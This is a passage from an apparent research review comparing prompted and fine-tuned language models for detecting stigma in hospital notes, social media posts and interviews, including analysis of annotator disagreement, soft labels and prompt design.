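Explanations can also be fluent and wrong. When Sethi and colleagues asked their prompted model to explain 186 apparent false alarms, it withdrew only one, although the addiction specialist judged 152 to be too sensitive or unrelated to substance use. The fine-tuned model withdrew 45 of its 93. So fine-tuned models can give reasons too, at least when they started out as general chat models, but asking for a reason may change the answer.

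### The case for training

Sethi and colleagues also have the most impressive number on the side of training. After fine-tuning on about 54,000 notes from intensive care, Llama-3 labelled 97.2% of the test notes correctly. Its macro-F1, averaged over notes with and without stigma, was 0.970. The same model scored 0.890 when the prompt contained the guideline, and about 0.84 with only a question. (The study calls the guideline prompt "in-context learning", but it contained no labelled notes.)

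A word list did much of the labelling, however. The team produced the labels in three steps:

1. They searched about two million notes for terms that the guideline discourages, such as "addict", and found 42,641 notes.
2. They sorted these with rules about quotation marks, context and who was speaking, and the specialist reviewed cases that the rules didn't settle. This left 38,552 stigmatising notes and 4,089 harmless ones.
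3. They added 34,463 notes that contained none of the terms, and labelled them all non-stigmatising.

Every note with a positive label therefore contains a listed term, and most notes with a negative label contain none. By these totals, the search from the first step would agree with 95% of the final labels without a language model. (The counts for the test set are inconsistent with this and suggest 86%.) Either way, most of the 97.2% could come from recognising listed words. The study's baseline keyword search does much worse, with a macro-F1 of 0.68, perhaps because it compares single words with the list and so can't match a phrase like "alcohol abuse".

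The better evidence for training comes from the test notes that contain a listed term. On these, the fine-tuned model scored 0.896 and the prompted one 0.690, so fine-tuning did teach the model something about context. The lead may be partly due to how the models received the notes. The fine-tuned model got each note whole, while the prompted model got long notes in pieces of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A single flagged piece was enough to flag the whole note, which gave the prompted model more chances to raise a false alarm.

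The team then tested the fine-tuned model on notes from a Wisconsin hospital system, which they labelled by the same procedure. On a sample with equal numbers of stigmatising and harmless notes, its macro-F1 was 0.978. On all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72% were stigmatising, it was 0.759. Even the lower figure overstates how well the model identified stigmatising notes, because it averages a near-perfect F1 on the harmless notes with an F1 of about 0.52 on the stigmatising ones. Since the model found nearly all the stigmatising notes, an F1 of 0.52 implies that only about 36% of its flags were correct. Harmless notes were so common that wrongly flagging just over 1% of them produced roughly 3,600 false alarms. The team did not test the prompted model in Wisconsin.

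Trained models have a much narrower lead over prompted ones in work on HIV. In *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models*, Chen, Khan and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the University of Florida, searched 2.9 million notes on patients with HIV for 91 keywords and drew a sample of 1,332 sentences. The annotators found these very hard to label, with an initial kappa of 0.286. After discussion, experts confirmed 230 as related to stigma and assigned each to one or more of four types, such as fear of disclosing the diagnosis and a negative self-image.

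The models only sorted those 230 sentences by type of stigma, so their scores don't measure whether they could detect stigma.

The test set is also tiny. The study doesn't give its size, but the reported accuracies for each type are fractions of 38, such as 31/38 = 0.8158. Four types make 152 yes-or-no decisions, of which 46 should be yes. From there it is possible to recover the counts behind the scores:

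| Method | Correct yes answers, of 46 | False alarms | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 26 | 12 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B), five examples | 31 | 28 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS (20B), five examples | 27 | 21 | 0.57 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 21 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Always "yes" | 46 | 106 | 0.46 |

GatorTron's lead over Llama was so small that two more missed sentences would have put Llama first. GatorTron is a medical language model, and its developers had trained it on a large collection of notes from the same hospital system before anyone fine-tuned it for stigma, which gave it an advantage. BERT, a general model that predates RoBERTa, had no such preparation. For two of the four types it answered "no" to every test sentence, perhaps because it had only about 140 labelled sentences to learn from. When the prompted models were given no examples, up to 32% of their answers for a given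 type were unusable.

Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *StutterStigma-TR*, used a far larger test set and found a far larger gap. They collected 6,019 Turkish posts on X that mention stuttering. Four annotators with training in speech and language therapy, one of whom stutters, sorted the posts into stigmatising, supportive, and neutral or contextual. An outside reader who stutters separately labelled 750 of the posts and agreed with the final label on 84% of them. The researchers fine-tuned a Turkish version of BERT on 4,815 posts and tested it on the other 1,204. They also prompted two general models with definitions and decision rules, but no examples.

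| Method | Macro-F1, three classes | Macro-F1, stigma or not |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Turkish BERT with added components | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Word counts and a linear classifier, trained on the same posts | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), prompted | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Turkish-Llama (8B), prompted | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The word-count classifier beat both language models, even though its method is decades old and can barely take context into account. That is strong evidence for the value of labelled data, at least in comparison with prompting models of this size. The added components, which mark the word for stuttering and track features such as spelling, made much less difference. In a matched comparison, they raised the three-class score from 0.72 to 0.74 and left the two-class score almost unchanged.

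Dölek and Sadeghzadeh say their result covers only these two models and prompts. Neither model has more than about 8 billion parameters, and posts in Turkish slang are probably a hard test for a small general model. Nobody has published a leading 2026 model's score on the same posts, which a sceptic of training would want to see.

### A trained model on unfamiliar texts

The main objection to training is that a model may learn the peculiarities of one dataset as signs of stigma. The interview corpus in *What is Stigma Attributed to?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. A chatbot interviewed 684 people about Avery, a fictional person with depression. It asked seven main questions, including whether Avery was to blame for the situation, whether the participant would feel afraid of Avery and whether they would accept Avery as a tenant. It asked follow-up questions when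 answers were short.

Two research assistants, hired full-time for three months, labelled 4,141 excerpts as either non-stigmatising or one of seven kinds of stigma, with a kappa of 0.71. Their threshold for stigma was quite low. When one participant said they would happily rent a flat to Avery but would "have to think more about it" before sharing a home, the assistants labelled this as social distance, one of the kinds of stigma. They labelled 54% of the excerpts non-stigmatising.

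Prompting did well on this corpus once the prompt included the whole codebook. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.456 over the eight labels with a bare instruction, 0.576 with one example and 0.757 with the codebook. Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 0.752 with the codebook, but Llama-3.1 (8 billion) scored only 0.521.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 60% of the corpus, or about 2,500 excerpts. They report a macro-F1 of 0.885, which would be a decisive win for training, but the number can't be right. The F1 for any label is at most the ordinary average of its precision and recall, so macro-F1 can't exceed the average of macro-precision and macro-recall. Those are 0.747 and 0.766, which puts the ceiling at about 0.757. The other measures show almost no difference between the methods:

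| Method | Kappa with the reference labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B), full codebook | 0.767 | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o, full codebook | 0.763 | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.755 | 83.2% |

Prompting with a codebook worked about as well as training on 2,500 labelled excerpts, as long as the prompted model was large. RoBERTa is hundreds of times smaller than Llama-3.3, so an organisation that already has the labels could run it much more cheaply.

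Baes and colleagues then tested whether training on these interviews would help a model detect stigma in ordinary writing. They merged the seven kinds of stigma into one and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its F1 was 0.911 on held-out interviews but only 0.266 on their own set of 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts. It flagged about 76% of those texts, though only 19% contain stigma, and it missed a third of the ones that do. Flagging every text would have given a higher F1 of 0.31.

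Baes and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to react to any evaluative talk about mental illness. This would work fairly well in the interviews, because the chatbot asks people directly what they think of Avery. But news stories and Reddit posts mention mental illness for many other reasons.

Differences between the two datasets caused some of the collapse. The interviews are all about depression, whereas the 470 texts cover six conditions, and only 4 of the 79 texts about depression contain stigma. The labels also differ, because Meng and colleagues recorded the speaker's own attitudes, while Baes and colleagues also count reports by people who have been stigmatised. A model trained on the interviews had no examples of such reports to learn from.

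Training on texts from the new setting stopped the model from overcounting, but its F1 was only 0.310. Baes and colleagues divided their 470 texts into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. Adding the interviews to the training data gave an F1 of 0.303. Each round of training included only about 70 stigmatising texts, so these results are weak evidence about what training on thousands could achieve.

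The four larger models that Baes and colleagues prompted scored between 0.30 and 0.51 on the same texts, depending on the model and the prompt. Prompting did better, but these scores aren't good either. The team deliberately made the set of texts difficult by adding some on which models had disagreed.

Trained models can still work in a new place. Sethi and colleagues' model worked about as well on the balanced sample from Wisconsin as it had in Boston. But both hospitals' notes came from intensive care, and the same word list and rules produced both sets of labels. Performance seems to depend on whether the new texts resemble the old ones and whether "stigma" still means the same thing. A city that trained a model on council meetings would have little reason to trust it on Reddit until someone had checked it against a few hundred labelled Reddit posts.

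### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In each of these studies, something besides the choice between prompting and training could explain part of the result.

| Study and measure | Best prompted | Best trained | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, discharge summaries, F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | The model |
| Sethi and colleagues, notes with listed terms, macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.90 | Notes in pieces or whole |
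| Chen and colleagues, types of HIV stigma, micro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.62 | The model, and its earlier training on local notes |
| Dölek and Sadeghzadeh, stigma or not, macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | The model; the prompts had no examples |
| Meng and colleagues, interviews, kappa | 0.77 | 0.76 | The model, by a factor of hundreds in size |
| Baes and colleagues, news and Reddit, F1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | The model; very few positive texts to train on |

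A fair comparison would take one model and both prompt and fine-tune it, as Sethi and colleagues did. But requiring the same model could remove one of the main attractions of fine-tuning, which is that a tiny, cheap model is often enough. A second comparison could therefore fix the budget and use the best model for each method. Researchers should report the two results separately because they measure different things.

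A fair comparison should also give both methods the same information. A fine-tuned model learns the codebook indirectly, from thousands of decisions that follow it. The prompt should therefore include the full codebook and some well-chosen examples, unless people would really use only a one-line question. On the interviews, the prompted model did poorly without the codebook but tied with the fine-tuned model when the prompt included it.

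Comparisons of the two approaches need to vary the number of labels and count every label used. Chen and colleagues used 30 labelled discharge sentences to choose the format of their prompts and another 500 to tune the fine-tuned models. In their results, prompting was far ahead of the small trained models with 32 labels, and training was slightly ahead with 3,543, but they report nothing in between. The HIV study falls in this gap, with about 140 training sentences, but its test set is too small to help much. These studies therefore offer very little guidance to a hospital that could obtain 300 labels, which is probably a common situation.

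The test texts matter at least as much as the models. Both hospital datasets with high scores began with a word list, as did the HIV and stuttering datasets, so none of them can show how a method handles stigma expressed without the listed words, where a general model ought to have its biggest advantage. Drawing texts at random would avoid this, but at the rate in Wisconsin, 1,000 notes would include about seven stigmatising ones. A workable compromise is to sample heavily from notes that a keyword search or any of the models flags, add a random sample of the others, and weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. People should label the texts without seeing any model's answer.

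Finally, researchers should test the claim that people can adapt a prompted model faster than a fine-tuned one. They could change one rule in the codebook and relabel the test set to match. One team would then edit the prompt, and another would relabel training texts and fine-tune again, each with the same number of working hours. A second test set, from another hospital or website, would show which method's performance drops more when the texts change.

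## A third view: there is no single human answer to match

People who prompt models and people who train them disagree about how best to reproduce the reference label. A third group of researchers objects to the reference label itself. If only one of three annotators sees stigma in a comment about a shelter, their disagreement is information about the comment, and a majority vote discards it. A model that also labels the comment as stigmatizing is marked wrong, although many readers might agree with it.

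*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) makes this case for hate speech and emotion. People's values and experience lead them to disagree in consistent ways, so a vote tends to overrule the same people repeatedly. Voting can also make the labels inconsistent. Large datasets divide the texts among many annotators, so three annotators may decide that a phrase is hateful and another three that it isn't. A model is then trained on similar texts with opposite labels, even if every annotator was consistent.

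One study compared two versions of BERT on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, usually three to a post. The first version was fine-tuned to predict the majority label. The second had a separate output for each annotator, and its prediction was the majority vote of those outputs. The second version predicted the majority label slightly better, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3. On six emotions in Reddit posts, it scored higher on only two, or four once annotators with few labels were dropped, and the scores of the two versions largely overlapped.

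The gain in accuracy is therefore small. The separate outputs are more useful for showing which posts people are likely to disagree about. On the Gab posts, the variance among the outputs, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.17 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when it got it right. A forum could use this variance to send doubtful posts to a moderator. The extra outputs added only about two minutes to a 20-minute training run.

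### How much annotators of stigma disagree

Low agreement is normal in tasks like these. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists kappas of 0.46 for a well-known hate speech dataset and 0.27 for a dataset of emotions.

Experts also disagree about what counts as stigma. The annotators in Baes and colleagues' study of mental health stigma were two psychology professors and two doctoral students, all specialists in the subject. On average, two of them agreed on whether a text contained stigma 66% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.40. At that rate, three annotators who labelled every text would all agree on only about half. They mostly disagreed about where stigma begins. On the few texts that everyone marked as stigma, they largely agreed about its type.

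Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite research that attributes disagreement to random slips, unclear instructions, ambiguous texts and differences between annotators. These causes are hard to tell apart. For one round of labelling, for example, Baes and colleagues added an explicit decision rule and also replaced one of the professors with a doctoral student. The student marked 67% of the 150 texts as stigma, while the other two annotators marked 30% and 25%.

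The published agreement figures imply that the newcomer was the only annotator to say yes on 42 to 45 texts. The other two were alone in saying yes on at most nine texts combined. Random mistakes would not be so concentrated in one person. The newcomer clearly had a lower threshold, but may have misunderstood the rule or may have noticed stigma that the others missed. A majority vote would have overruled the newcomer on all of those texts. The team instead used discussion, which at least gives a lone annotator a chance to persuade the others.

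### How the vote rule changes the result

Under Karr and colleagues' majority vote, 42 of 1,698 texts count as "not in my backyard", but only four of those were unanimous. Another 135 texts got one vote out of three and count as negative. Opposition to shelters therefore appears in 0.2% of the texts if the label requires three votes, 2.5% if it requires two, and 10.4% if it requires one.

Exactly one annotator saw opposition in about 16% of the Reddit texts. Those texts count as opposition when the reference requires one vote, but not when it requires two. Switching from two votes to one therefore changed the six models' combined error on Reddit from 10.9 points too high to 5.3 points too low.

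Soft labels avoid the need to choose a rule by recording the share of annotators who said yes, so a text with one yes vote out of three gets 0.33. For this category, the average soft label over all the texts gives an opposition prevalence of 4.4%. The table shows each model's prevalence gap across all four sources, recalculated from the published gaps (pooled over prompts with and without examples) and the vote counts.

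| Model | Gap if two votes are needed | Gap with soft labels | Gap if one vote is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +2.4 | +0.5 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0 | +2.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.8 | +2.9 | −3.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | +14.4 | +12.5 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | +15.9 | +14.0 | +8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +27.4 | +25.5 | +19.5 |

The three closed models overcount or undercount opposition depending on the vote rule, while the three small models overcount it under every rule. Qwen labels about 30% of the texts as opposition, nearly three times as many as at least one annotator did. Disagreement between annotators can therefore explain the mismatch for some of these models, but not for all of them.

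### Whether models fail where people disagree

If models were mostly wrong on texts that divide people, a low score would partly reflect the difficulty of the question. To check this, Baes and colleagues sorted their 470 texts by difficulty, based on how much the annotators disagreed and how confident they felt, and then averaged the errors of all 20 combinations of model and prompt.

| Difficulty for annotators | Texts | Average error rate | Share of all errors |
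|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 232 | 24% | 38% |
| Moderate | 190 | 36% | 46% |
| Hard | 48 | 51% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On the hard texts, the models did no better than chance. Some of this pattern may come from the texts that the team added because three of the four tested models disagreed on them. Since the question was yes-or-no, at least one model must have been wrong on each of those texts. If they were also hard for people, the link between difficulty and error would look stronger than it is in ordinary text.

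The hard texts also account for only about a sixth of the errors, because there are so few of them. More than a third were on easy texts, where the annotators had little trouble. The median error rate on easy texts was 10% but the average was 24%, so there must be a minority that most of the combinations got wrong, and those errors look like ordinary model mistakes.

Rashid (2026) found a similar result when testing models on a different task, which was to classify the sentiment, rather than the stigma, of Reddit posts about weight in pregnancy. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made 52 errors on 150 posts, and 29 of them were on posts where the two main experts had disagreed. The experts disagreed on 41% of posts overall, so about 21 errors would have fallen on such posts if errors were spread evenly. If the experts disagreed at the same rate on the test posts, Gemini's error rate was about 47% where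 they disagreed and 26% where they agreed.

Rashid's results suggest that comparing two models, though cheap, is not a reliable way to find the posts people would disagree about. Gemini and an open-weight OpenAI model gave the same label to 92% of 400 other posts, far above the 59% agreement between the experts. On comments, the two models agreed only 46% of the time. Their agreement seems to depend more on the kind of text than on how clear it would be to a person.

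### Asking a model to predict the split

If annotators' disagreement is worth keeping, a natural test of a model is how well it predicts that disagreement. Suppose one in three annotators marks a text as stigma. A model that predicts 40% is off by about 7 percentage points, while an answer of "no" (0%) is off by 33 and "yes" (100%) by 67. Scoring against the majority vote would count the "no" as fully correct.

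Soft labels based on three annotators are very rough, though. If one reader in five would find a text stigmatising, three randomly chosen annotators would all say no about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the text would get a soft label of 0 instead of 0.2. The method needs more annotators than most stigma studies have used.

The main tests of this idea come from Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same datasets. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. Teams could predict the spread of labels for each text, each annotator's label, or both.

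The three best systems did both by predicting the individual labels and then adding them up. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second overall this way. They gave a language model ten examples of how a particular annotator had labelled other texts, then asked it to label a new text as that person would. An organisation could do this with a prompt alone, as long as it had recorded who gave which label.

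Individual annotators' labels are still hard to predict. On irony, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. No other team was significantly better than that guess. The dataset had 506 annotators, many of whom had probably labelled too few texts to reveal much about their habits. The margin was wider on sarcasm, which annotators rated from 1 to 6. The winner's average error was 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for always guessing the most frequent rating. All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system could predict labels from annotators it hadn't seen.

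A simpler option is to ask the model what share of annotators would say yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with asking the model for a label ten times and counting the answers, using data on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On the most contested texts, asking for the share gave the closer prediction in 98% of matched comparisons. Repeated answers mostly measure how certain the model is rather than how much people disagree.

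They also compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason on problems that have one checkable answer. The reasoning models came closer to the real split in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of texts, but in only 18% on the contested texts. Their training may make them less likely to predict that people will disagree. The reasoning models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Adding labelled examples to the prompt helped with hate speech in general, but made no clear difference on contested hate speech posts.

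### Whose judgement counts

A soft label still depends on who the annotators are. Experts know the research on stigma, while crowd workers are cheaper and may be more like the general public. People who have been homeless or have a mental illness know from experience which remarks do damage. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite several studies in which such groups gave different labels. Feminist and anti-racist activists consistently disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. People from communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own lives when labelling aggression, and their labels differed from graduate students' labels.

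Someone with that kind of experience will usually be outnumbered on a panel of three, and even more so on a crowd work website. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues, from a large body of earlier research, that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male point of view. This may not hold for stigma research, where a handful of trained specialists often do the labelling, though they may share blind spots of their own.

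Studies of stigma have given people with lived experience quite different roles:

- Baes and colleagues did not include them as a separate group of annotators, and list this as a limitation. They cite a 2022 study of schizophrenia stigma on Twitter in which users of mental health services supervised the training of the classifier.
- Karr and colleagues worked with non-profit staff, some of whom had experienced housing instability, to choose the categories. The published vote counts don't separate the staff who annotated from the researchers.
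- Dölek and Sadeghzadeh had one annotator who stutters and an outside reader who does too.

That reader agreed with 84% of the final labels, which suggests that the labels made sense to at least one person who stutters, though one person can't represent everyone who does. Without the same figure for a reader who doesn't stutter, we can't tell whether the other 16% reflects lived experience or the usual disagreement between any two readers.

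### Telling a model whom to imitate

There is only weak evidence that a profile in the prompt, such as "label this as a 60-year-old woman who has been homeless would", can replace annotators with lived experience, and almost none of that evidence concerns stigma. The approach is attractive because recruiting these annotators takes time and money.

The closest study is on hate speech. According to Karr and colleagues, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi et al., 2025) found that people's labels vary with how their own background relates to that of the group under attack. It also found that models given a persona could show different patterns of bias from people. A model given a profile can therefore change its answers without getting any closer to those of the people the profile describes.

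The best newer evidence comes from the 2025 competition, where the winning team gave its language model both the annotators' demographic details and examples of their earlier labels. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the examples improved the predictions a lot, while the demographics made almost no difference. For sarcasm, the only details available were age and gender, which are unlikely to predict much about anyone's sense of humour. However, another team fine-tuned the much smaller RoBERTa and found that nationality and ethnicity helped. Training can teach a model how a group labelled thousands of texts, whereas a model prompted with only a profile has to rely on what it already associates with that group.

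Asking for several points of view at once has also had mixed results. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hateful, offensive and abusive language. One prompt asked whether a tweet was xenophobic or Islamophobic, and told the model to consider the views of Muslim immigrants and of people from other backgrounds. Although such prompts are meant to recover minority views, they made the models better at predicting the majority label, and the models still struggled to predict how annotators had split.

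For now, a team that wants to know how people with lived experience would label its texts should ask some of them. Even a few dozen labels from each person could be used as examples in a prompt, and would also let the team check how well the model imitates that person.

### The case for one answer

The main reply to this view is that a codebook exists to settle what "stigma" means. A city that pays for a count of comments opposing a shelter wants to know how many comments meet its definition, whatever each annotator thinks of them. If the codebook's rule is that sympathy elsewhere in a text doesn't cancel a negative generalisation, an annotator who lets it cancel one has made a mistake. Keeping that label to respect the annotator's perspective would only add an error to the data.

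Some evidence supports this. Chen, Alfred and Cohen's annotators answered a narrow question about particular words and rarely disagreed. But a written rule doesn't always help. When Baes and colleagues introduced one, agreement between the two returning annotators rose only from 68% to 69%. The two rounds used different texts, so the rule may have improved agreement by more than that.

The votes on "not in my backyard" are difficult to explain as occasional mistakes. If there were one right answer, and each annotator independently recognised 90% of the texts that truly oppose a shelter, about three quarters of the texts with a majority would be unanimous. Only 4 out of 42 were. To produce so few, each annotator would have to miss about three quarters of the true cases, which is very unlikely for trained people. More likely, they had different ideas of what counts as opposition. A fuller definition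 might help them agree, but nobody has tried one on these texts.

Researchers can separate mistakes from real disagreement by collecting a little more data. The cheapest check is to have annotators label some texts again after a few weeks without seeing their first answers. Most slips will disappear the second time, leaving the settled opinions. More annotators also help, because a dissenting label is less likely to be a slip when several people give it independently. For this reason, Ni and colleagues counted a text as contested only if at least two annotators had voted against the majority.

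VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, uses a more thorough method. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a reason for each label. They then judged whether each label was valid given its reason, making 7,732 judgements in total. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator who chose it later rejected it. If other annotators accepted a label they had not chosen themselves, the text probably has more than one defensible reading.

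For stigma, the second round could cover only the texts on which annotators disagreed. In the "not in my backyard" category, that would be 173 of the 1,698 texts. The researchers could then correct the mistakes and use soft labels for the texts on which people still disagreed.

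## Whether definitions, examples or decision rules bring models closer to annotators

Researchers can put the annotators' written rules in a model's prompt, along with definitions and examples, which should make the model agree with the annotators more often. Baes and colleagues ran the most direct test of this for stigma in May 2026. An explicit rule made models flag fewer texts. Most of the flags it removed were wrong, but most of the remaining flags were wrong too. The paper concludes that explicit rules improve detection, which is a broader claim than its figures support.

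### Five prompts and four models

The test used all 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts, 87 of which contain stigma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Flash (Google) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) each labelled the whole set five times, with a different prompt each time:

1. a bare question asking whether the text contains stigma
2. the question and Link and Phelan's definition, in one sentence
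3. the question and ten example sentences, all of which contain stigma
4. the question, the definition and the examples
5. the question, the definition, the examples and a decision rule

Under the rule, a text contains stigma if it attributes a negative trait to people with a mental health condition or those associated with them, or directs negative emotion, bad treatment or demeaning language at them. The text does not count as stigma if the hostility is unrelated to the condition, or if the writer only mentions or criticises other people's attitudes.

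| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Prevalence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bare question | 0.310 | 0.655 | 0.421 | +20.6 |
| | Everything | 0.397 | 0.356 | 0.376 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Bare question | 0.281 | 0.862 | 0.424 | +38.3 |
| | Everything | 0.325 | 0.747 | 0.453 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bare question | 0.386 | 0.736 | 0.506 | +16.8 |
| | Everything | 0.356 | 0.552 | 0.432 | +10.2 |
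| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Bare question | 0.268 | 0.345 | 0.302 | +5.3 |
| | Everything | 0.314 | 0.494 | 0.384 | +10.6 |

Sonnet's gap narrowed greatly, but it missed 56 of the 87 stigmatising texts. Its 47 false alarms nearly offset those misses in the total. F1 fell for Sonnet and Gemini and rose for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. With the bare question, Gemini had the highest F1 of all 20 combinations, and DeepSeek scored slightly below the 0.31 that a program flagging every text would get.

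All four changes in F1 are small compared with the uncertainty. Gemini's 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.58 with the bare question and from 0.35 to 0.52 with the full prompt, and the intervals overlap for the other three models too. But both prompts used the same texts, so a test that compares a model's two answers to each text might find a difference. Sonnet's loss of recall is much clearer, since its two intervals don't overlap.

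### What the rule itself changed

The fourth and fifth prompts differ only in the decision rule. Comparing the first and last prompts can't isolate the rule's effect because they differ in three ways. These counts are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct flags, without → with the rule | False alarms, without → with the rule | F1, without → with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 → 31 | 86 → 47 | 0.427 → 0.376 |
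| GPT-5.5 | 69 → 65 | 140 → 135 | 0.466 → 0.453 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 → 48 | 127 → 87 | 0.449 → 0.432 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 → 43 | 131 → 94 | 0.367 → 0.384 |

Across the four models, the rule removed 121 false alarms and 40 correct flags. If each model had withdrawn the same number of flags at random, together they would have lost about 52 correct flags. So the rule did help the models choose which flags to drop, but only a little, and about half of that benefit came from DeepSeek. The rule mainly made the models require stronger signs of stigma before answering yes.

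Baes and colleagues cite accuracy as evidence for the rule, which raised it for every model, by between 0.2 points (GPT-5.5) and 6.6 points (DeepSeek). But when most flags are wrong, withdrawing flags at random also raises accuracy. Withdrawing all of them would raise it to 81.5%, higher than any model reached with any prompt. They also cite precision, which rose for three of the four models. A forum that mainly wants to avoid wrongly accusing people might therefore still want the rule, even though it lowered F1 for three models.

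Adding the definition brought the models' counts closer together. DeepSeek went from 112 flagged texts with the bare question to 193, while GPT-5.5 went from 267 to 184. Taken literally, the definition is stricter than the annotators were, so it should have made every model flag fewer texts, but DeepSeek flagged more and so evidently didn't take it literally. Perhaps because the prompt attributes the definition to psychologists, all the models adopted a similarly broad, academic sense of "stigma". Adding the examples and the rule spread the counts out again, from 78 for Sonnet to 200 for GPT-5.5.

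The fifth prompt is also a poor copy of the annotators' instructions. It keeps the definition that requires several components together, then adds a rule that requires only one. According to the study, the annotators' rule included a fifth sign of stigma, the use of a condition's name as a metaphor or insult, which the prompt leaves out. Under the prompt, the model should answer yes even when a text only reports stigma by someone else, whereas the annotators did so only if the passage itself displayed a stigmatising attribution, treatment or wording. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would therefore still disagree with the reference labels on some texts.

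Models also helped to choose the texts. The team added texts on which Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5 disagreed. It also used GPT-5.2 Pro, a relative of GPT-5.5, to pick out 350 texts that the model classified as stigmatising, and kept 231 for annotation. Texts that models misclassify are therefore more common in this set than in ordinary news or Reddit posts, and false alarms probably are too. The selection could also favour some prompts over others. If the disagreements came from a short prompt, for instance, the set would contain extra texts on which short prompts fail, and longer prompts would look better than they are.

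### Where the rule clearly helped

The same study has much better evidence for decision rules on a second task, in which the models decided whether the stigma in the 87 stigmatising texts was expressed, experienced or both.

| Model | Bare question | Definition and examples | Definition, examples and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.1% | 69.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.5% | 55.2% | 80.5% |
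| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 51.7% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |

Always answering "expressed" would be right on 49 of the 87 texts, or 56%. With the bare question, three of the models scored within one text of that. With the decision rule, GPT-5.5 got 71 right and Gemini got 70, while DeepSeek did not improve. The gains for GPT-5.5 and Gemini over the bare question are larger than the uncertainty shown by the intervals.

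The rule probably helped because it contains information that a model cannot infer on its own. The annotators' rule for this question always counts self-stigma as both expressed and experienced, but another team could just as reasonably have counted it as experienced alone. A model given this rule can apply it to most of the 23 texts labelled "both". It is much harder to state in a sentence how bad a remark has to be to count as stigma, and the annotators often disagreed about this both before and after they got an explicit rule.

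Other studies fit this explanation. Meng and colleagues' codebook greatly improved GPT-4o's labels on the interviews about Avery, and Sethi and colleagues' guideline helped their prompted model on hospital notes whose labels were largely based on the same guideline. Instructions seem to help most when they describe how people arrived at the labels.

Baes and colleagues also tested finer distinctions, and suggest that examples help with broad types of stigma and definitions with closely related stereotypes, such as blame and weakness of character. Their results support the claim about examples fairly well. Examples raised accuracy on stereotypes, emotions and discrimination for three of the four models and left GPT-5.5's unchanged. The evidence about definitions is weak because it comes from only 49 texts. Definitions raised GPT-5.5's macro-F1 over the stereotypes from 0.50 to 0.56 but lowered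 Gemini's from 0.48 to 0.42.

### Adding examples in the homelessness study

Every prompt used by Karr and colleagues defines each of the 16 categories in one line. The few-shot version adds five labelled texts from the same kind of source as the text to be classified, so a prompt about a Reddit comment includes five labelled Reddit comments. Comparing results with and without these texts therefore shows what examples add to definitions.

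| Model | Macro-F1, zero-shot → few-shot | Micro-F1, zero-shot → few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 61.5 → 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 → 44.5 | 65.8 → 68.4 |
| Grok 4 | 30.1 → 34.3 | 48.7 → 55.3 |

The small models also improved, but from lower starting scores. For all three closed models, micro-F1 rose more than macro-F1, which suggests that the examples helped more with common categories, such as opinions and proposed solutions, than with rare ones.

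Even the two-point gains in macro-F1 may be slightly overstated. The researchers took the few-shot examples from their reference set, so unless they excluded those texts from the scoring, the models had already seen some of the answers. One of the examples is among only five texts labelled racist, and in a category that small, one extra correct answer can noticeably raise the average.

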